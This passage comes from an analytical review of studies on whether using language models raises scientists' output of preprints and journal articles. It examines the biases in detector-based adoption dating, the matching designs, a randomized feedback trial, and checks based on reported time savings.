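where $h_s$ is the probability of sentence $s$ in human text and $m_s$ its probability in machine text. An author becomes an adopter in the month of their first preprint with an $\alpha$ above a threshold, for which Renault and colleagues used 0.1.

This threshold is low enough that one polished sentence can meet it. Suppose that one sentence in an eight-sentence abstract is ten times as likely in machine text as in human text, and that the other seven are half as likely. The best estimate of $\alpha$ is then 0.15. The detector also can't identify which co-author used the tool, and it probably misses people who edit the machine's text heavily.

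The comparison group consists of similar authors with no flagged abstracts. The reconstruction covers only arXiv authors who posted at least four papers there between 2018 and 2021, and it follows their monthly output from January 2022 to June 2024. Each non-adopter gets a random adoption date so that their output can also be split into "before" and "after". The model accounts for differences in authors' normal output and for monthly changes that affect everyone. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core subfields of AI, where output was growing rapidly for other reasons.

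| Server | Preprints | Rise in output, all adopters | Rise, authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1.2 million | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv | 221,000 | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | 676,000 | 59.8% | 88.9% |

Authors with names that the researchers classified as Caucasian, at institutions in English-speaking countries, had smaller gains, from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. This would be expected if language models mainly save time on writing, because writing in English takes these authors the least effort. General ambition or better funding would explain the pattern less readily. The evidence would be stronger if each group's comparison authors came from the same countries, since output may have been growing faster in some countries for unrelated reasons.

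### Does the detector favor prolific authors?

Authors with more preprints have more chances of a flagged one, just as scientists with more papers have more chances of an AI label in the *Nature* study. The consequences are less severe here, because the design compares authors with their own earlier output, and someone who always posts a lot shows no change. The remaining problem is the one that Renault and colleagues found in the dating of adoption. If the detector flags a share $p$ of all preprints, expected output just before adoption is only $1-p$ times its normal level, so a mere return to normal looks like a lasting rise by a factor of

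$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The original team's reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, gives the detector's actual flag rate as 14.7%. If preprints arrive at random around a steady average, that rate would produce a false rise of about 17%. A stricter threshold of $\alpha > 0.5$ lowers the flag rate to 5.4% and the false rise to about 6%.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output never changes. With adoption dated from the first flagged paper, a standard test found a significant rise in 99.8% of cases. With random dates it found one in 4.9%, about as often as chance should produce. They then returned to the real preprints and replaced the detector with rules that know nothing about language models. Flagging every abstract with the word "data", "paper" or "find" produced an average effect of 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, slightly more than the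 0.36 they obtained with the detector itself. (On this scale 0.36 is a rise of 43%.)

Those three words are very common, and the false effect grows with the share of papers flagged, so a fair test needs a meaningless rule that flags as many papers as the detector does. Renault and colleagues also flagged papers at random, which produced a false effect of 0.16 when they flagged 10% of papers and 0.31 when they flagged 20%. Interpolating to the detector's rate of 14.7% gives about 0.23, which leaves 0.13 of the original 0.36. In their reply, Kusumegi and colleagues randomly flagged papers at the detector's rate and found that the detector's estimate was higher by 0.119, or about 13%.

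The two teams' numbers are much closer than their conclusions. About two-thirds of the apparent effect on arXiv seems to come from the dating rule, leaving about a third. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that the true remainder is larger, because random flags also tend to land on people who really adopted language models, so the benchmark includes some of the real effect.

They also tried designs that avoid the problem. In one, they classified authors by their 2023 preprints and compared their output in the first half of 2022 with the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17.3%, or by 25.1% with the stricter threshold, while the same procedure on data from before ChatGPT showed practically no change. This design has no comparison group, so it counts any general increase in posting as an effect of AI.

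Another analysis matched each new adopter with authors who had posted the same number of preprints that month and had none flagged so far, including some who adopted later. The adopters' advantage was then 7%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 9%. The reply calls this a lower bound, because later adopters' own gains raise the comparison group's output. However, that reasoning covers only the dating problem, and the estimate could still be too high if researchers adopt when they already have papers on the way. A researcher with three finished projects to write up has more reason to use a chatbot than one whose experiment has just failed, and in that case the coming papers cause the adoption.

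For arXiv, a range of 7% to 25% is easier to defend than the original 36.2%. Renault and colleagues tested only arXiv, but the larger figures for bioRxiv and SSRN depend on the same dating rule, so they probably need a similar correction.

### Writing and quality

A rise in preprints is worth less if the additional ones are poor. Kusumegi and colleagues looked at this through the complexity of the writing, which they measured with the Flesch Reading Ease score:

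$$206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Long sentences and long words lower the score, so the researchers reversed its sign to measure complexity. They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of each preprint posted since 2023.

Abstracts with signs of language model use were more complex on all three preprint servers. Among these preprints, more complex writing was associated with a lower chance of publication, whereas among the rest it was associated with a higher chance. The researchers found the same pattern when they used reviewers' scores instead of publication, in 28,000 referee reports on the 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2024. They conclude that complex machine-written language often hides weak research.

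This is good evidence that reviewers can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of careful work, but not that language models make anyone's research worse. Among flagged abstracts, complexity probably reflects how much of the text the model rewrote, and the authors who rely on it most may be the least experienced. Their papers might have done badly in review anyway. The reversal also comes from comparing flagged preprints with each other, so it doesn't show whether adopters' additional preprints were worse than their earlier ones.

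Adopters also seem to have changed what they read. They became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references were about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited than before. This shift is nearly the opposite of the narrowing in the *Nature* study. The tools may explain the difference, since a chatbot can find an obscure book as easily as a famous article, while a neural network requires a large dataset, which draws its users to topics that have one.

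### Peer-reviewed papers in the social sciences

Careers depend more on peer-reviewed papers than on preprints, which anyone can post. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) studied journal articles in economics, psychology and the other social sciences. The paper, revised in October 2026, now covers publications from 2019 to 2025.

The researchers started with 65 terms, such as "delve", that earlier research had linked to machine-written text, and kept the 12 whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They counted an author as a user of AI writing tools if these terms made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They paired each of 53,709 users with a non-user who had a similar publication record, career length, field, gender and linguistic distance from English.

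Users' output rose by 19% relative to their matches in 2023, by 42% in 2024 and by 72% in 2025. The matched authors had averaged 0.64 papers a year in 2022, so a 72% increase is about one additional paper every two years. As with the preprints, the gain was larger in countries whose languages are far from English (97%) than in English-speaking ones (57%). It was also larger for early-career researchers (82%) than for senior ones (64%).

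The number of papers that users published in the top 5% of journals rose by 81%, and the average standing of the journals they published in rose by about 1%. The standing of a user's best journal each year rose by 5%, while that of the worst fell by 3%. Some of this widening is expected, because someone who publishes more papers has more chances of both very good and very bad placements. When the researchers held the number of papers constant, most of the decline at the bottom disappeared, but about half of the improvement at the top remained.

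There are reasons to think these large estimates are too high. The two groups' output ran in parallel before ChatGPT, but this supports the design less than it normally would, because the researchers had matched authors on their output in each of those years, so the trends were bound to coincide. The 19% rise in 2023 is also suspiciously early. A social science paper often takes a year or more to get through peer review, so many of that year's papers must have been written before ChatGPT was released, although ChatGPT could have helped with revisions.

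The bigger problem is again that authors who publish more papers have more chances to be counted as users. In a hypothetical group of 100 authors, everyone has an identical record and none of the marker words before ChatGPT. Over the next three years, half publish one paper and half publish three, and every paper has a 20% chance of containing a marker word. AI has no effect on anyone. Authors with one paper then have a 20% chance of counting as users, and authors with three have a 49% chance. The users average 2.4 papers and the non-users 1.8, a false gain of 36%. Matching on earlier output can't prevent this, because the authors differ only in what they published afterward.

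The marker words also became more common every year, so a paper from 2025 is more likely to contain one than a paper from 2023. People who happened to publish a lot in 2025 are therefore especially likely to count as users. This would create a false effect that grows over time, as the estimated effect does. The bias is weaker for authors who already used such words before ChatGPT, since one more marker word doesn't necessarily raise their average.

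Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that the link between output and classification may inflate their estimates, and that the *Nature* study has the same problem. When they varied the word list, thresholds and matching, their estimates for 2025 ranged from 52% to 88%. The lowest came from classifying authors only by their solo papers. But all these versions take both the classification and the output from 2023–2025. Classifying authors by their 2023 papers and measuring their output in 2025 would be a better test, as it was for the preprints.

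### A randomized trial

Random assignment would solve the selection problem, because chance would decide who gets the help, rather than ambition or funding. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 31,020 arXiv preprints from the first half of 2024 and randomly assigned about half to a treatment group, whose authors received an email with a link to detailed feedback from a language model. The other authors received nothing.

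Within a month, authors who received the feedback had posted 12.55% more revised versions than those who did not. Few authors revise a preprint in any given month, so this amounts to one additional revision for every 200 papers. Over the following year, among authors who had shown little sign of using language models before the trial, those who received the feedback used them slightly more. The detector's average estimate of machine-written text in their later abstracts was 15.0%, compared with 14.2% for those who did not receive it.

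Both effects are causal, though part of the first may come from simply receiving an email about one's paper. Neither is an effect on output, citations or promotion. The same authors' later publications could be counted from public records, but the trial changed behavior too little for the count to reveal an effect on output. Even if writing entirely with a language model doubled a scientist's output, a difference of 0.8 percentage points would raise it by only 0.8%. With about 45,000 authors whose output varies as much as in the earlier examples, chance alone could produce a gap of 2.6% in either direction. To measure an effect on careers, a trial would have to change how thousands of scientists work and then follow them for years.

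### How many papers the saved time could produce

Without such a trial, reported time savings offer a rough check on how large an effect could be. The savings of nearly seven hours a week that Codreanu and colleagues found in their survey would raise output by about 18% in a 45-hour week, if scientists put all of the time into more research of the same kind. The same reasoning works backward. To raise output by a factor of $R$, a scientist with a 45-hour week has to save $45 \times (1 - 1/R)$ hours:

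| Estimate | Rise in output | Hours saved per week that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv preprints, authors matched in the month of adoption | 7% | 2.9 |
| arXiv preprints, 2024 compared with 2022 | 17.3% | 6.6 |
| arXiv preprints, original estimate | 36.2% | 12.0 |
| Social science articles in 2025 | 72% | 18.8 |
| *Nature* study, all adopters | 202% | 30.1 |

The corrected preprint estimates fit the reported time savings well. The threefold gap would require adopters to save 30 hours out of 45, and AI to speed up nearly everything they do. If a tool helps with only a share $w$ of the work, output can't rise by more than a factor of $1/(1-w)$, however fast the tool is. For example, a scientist who spends a quarter of the week writing could produce at most a third more papers if AI did all the writing.

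The check has obvious weaknesses. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and the respondents reported spending substantial time verifying AI's work. A few people may save twenty hours even though the average is seven. Scientists can also increase their output by more than the saved time suggests if they put less work into each paper. Finally, the survey is from 2026, when the tools were far better than the ones most adopters in the *Nature* study had. This makes the threefold effect less plausible, unless the older tools saved more time than the newer ones.

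Data on actual use come mostly from the companies that sell the tools, and the data measure activity rather than results. In July 2026, OpenAI counted roughly 1.3 million weekly users of ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, who sent about 8.4 million messages a week. That is six or seven messages per person, which suggests many use it lightly. An earlier report by OpenAI (2026) describes researchers who use ChatGPT to survey literature, write code, analyze data and plan experiments. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), most scientists and engineers in that report use it for writing and communication, and the smallest share use it for analysis and calculation.

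Codreanu and colleagues combined their survey with a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they used some form of AI every day. Anthropic's survey of social scientists also relies on researchers' own reports of their AI use. We can't determine from these data whether heavy users publish more because of AI or because they were already the busiest people in their departments.

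### Different tools, years and outcomes

Even a perfect study of chatbots wouldn't directly test the *Nature* figures. The typical adopter in the *Nature* study trained or applied a model to analyze data, while adopters in the studies above used a language model to help with their abstracts. Codreanu and colleagues found little overlap between the tasks for which scientists use language models and those for which they use specialized models. A chemist who drafts every paper with ChatGPT but never mentions AI would count as an adopter in Kusumegi and colleagues' study but not in Hao and colleagues'.

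The studies also differ in the periods they cover and the outcomes they measure. The *Nature* figures cover 45 years, while the preprint study ends 19 months after ChatGPT's release. Neither before-and-after study measures how soon anyone leads a project, and Filimonovic and colleagues deliberately left out citations because papers from 2023 onward have had little time to collect any. The corrected preprint estimates are close to the 9.61% from the matched comparison of early careers, but this may well be a coincidence, because that figure is for a different technology seven years after adoption.

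The comparison of structural biologists with other life scientists also uses a difference-in-differences design. It comes closer in one respect, because AlphaFold is a research tool rather than a writing aid. It found no increase in papers, but it covers only one tool in one field. The Innovation Growth Lab, in its own study of AlphaFold 2, says that robust evidence on AI's wider effects on science is limited.

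Hao and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on papers published from 2023 onward. AI papers again received more citations than other papers, and in a comparison of 2.9 million researchers, adopters received more citations than non-adopters. The figures for this period cover citations but not papers per year, so they don't show whether the threefold gap in output also appears.

The study's results for what it calls the generative AI era don't test the effect of language models either. Older methods still led the list of AI methods, and in chemistry and geology language models didn't enter the top ten until 2025. Growth in AI papers sped up after ChatGPT's release, but only after a delay, which makes sense given how long research takes to publish. The study also compares adopters with everyone else, not the same scientists before and after adoption, so this comparison has the same selection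 problems as the full study.

The period is too short to repeat the career analysis. A scientist who used a language model for a first paper in 2023 had at most 27 months on record when the data ended, far less than the average time before leading a project.
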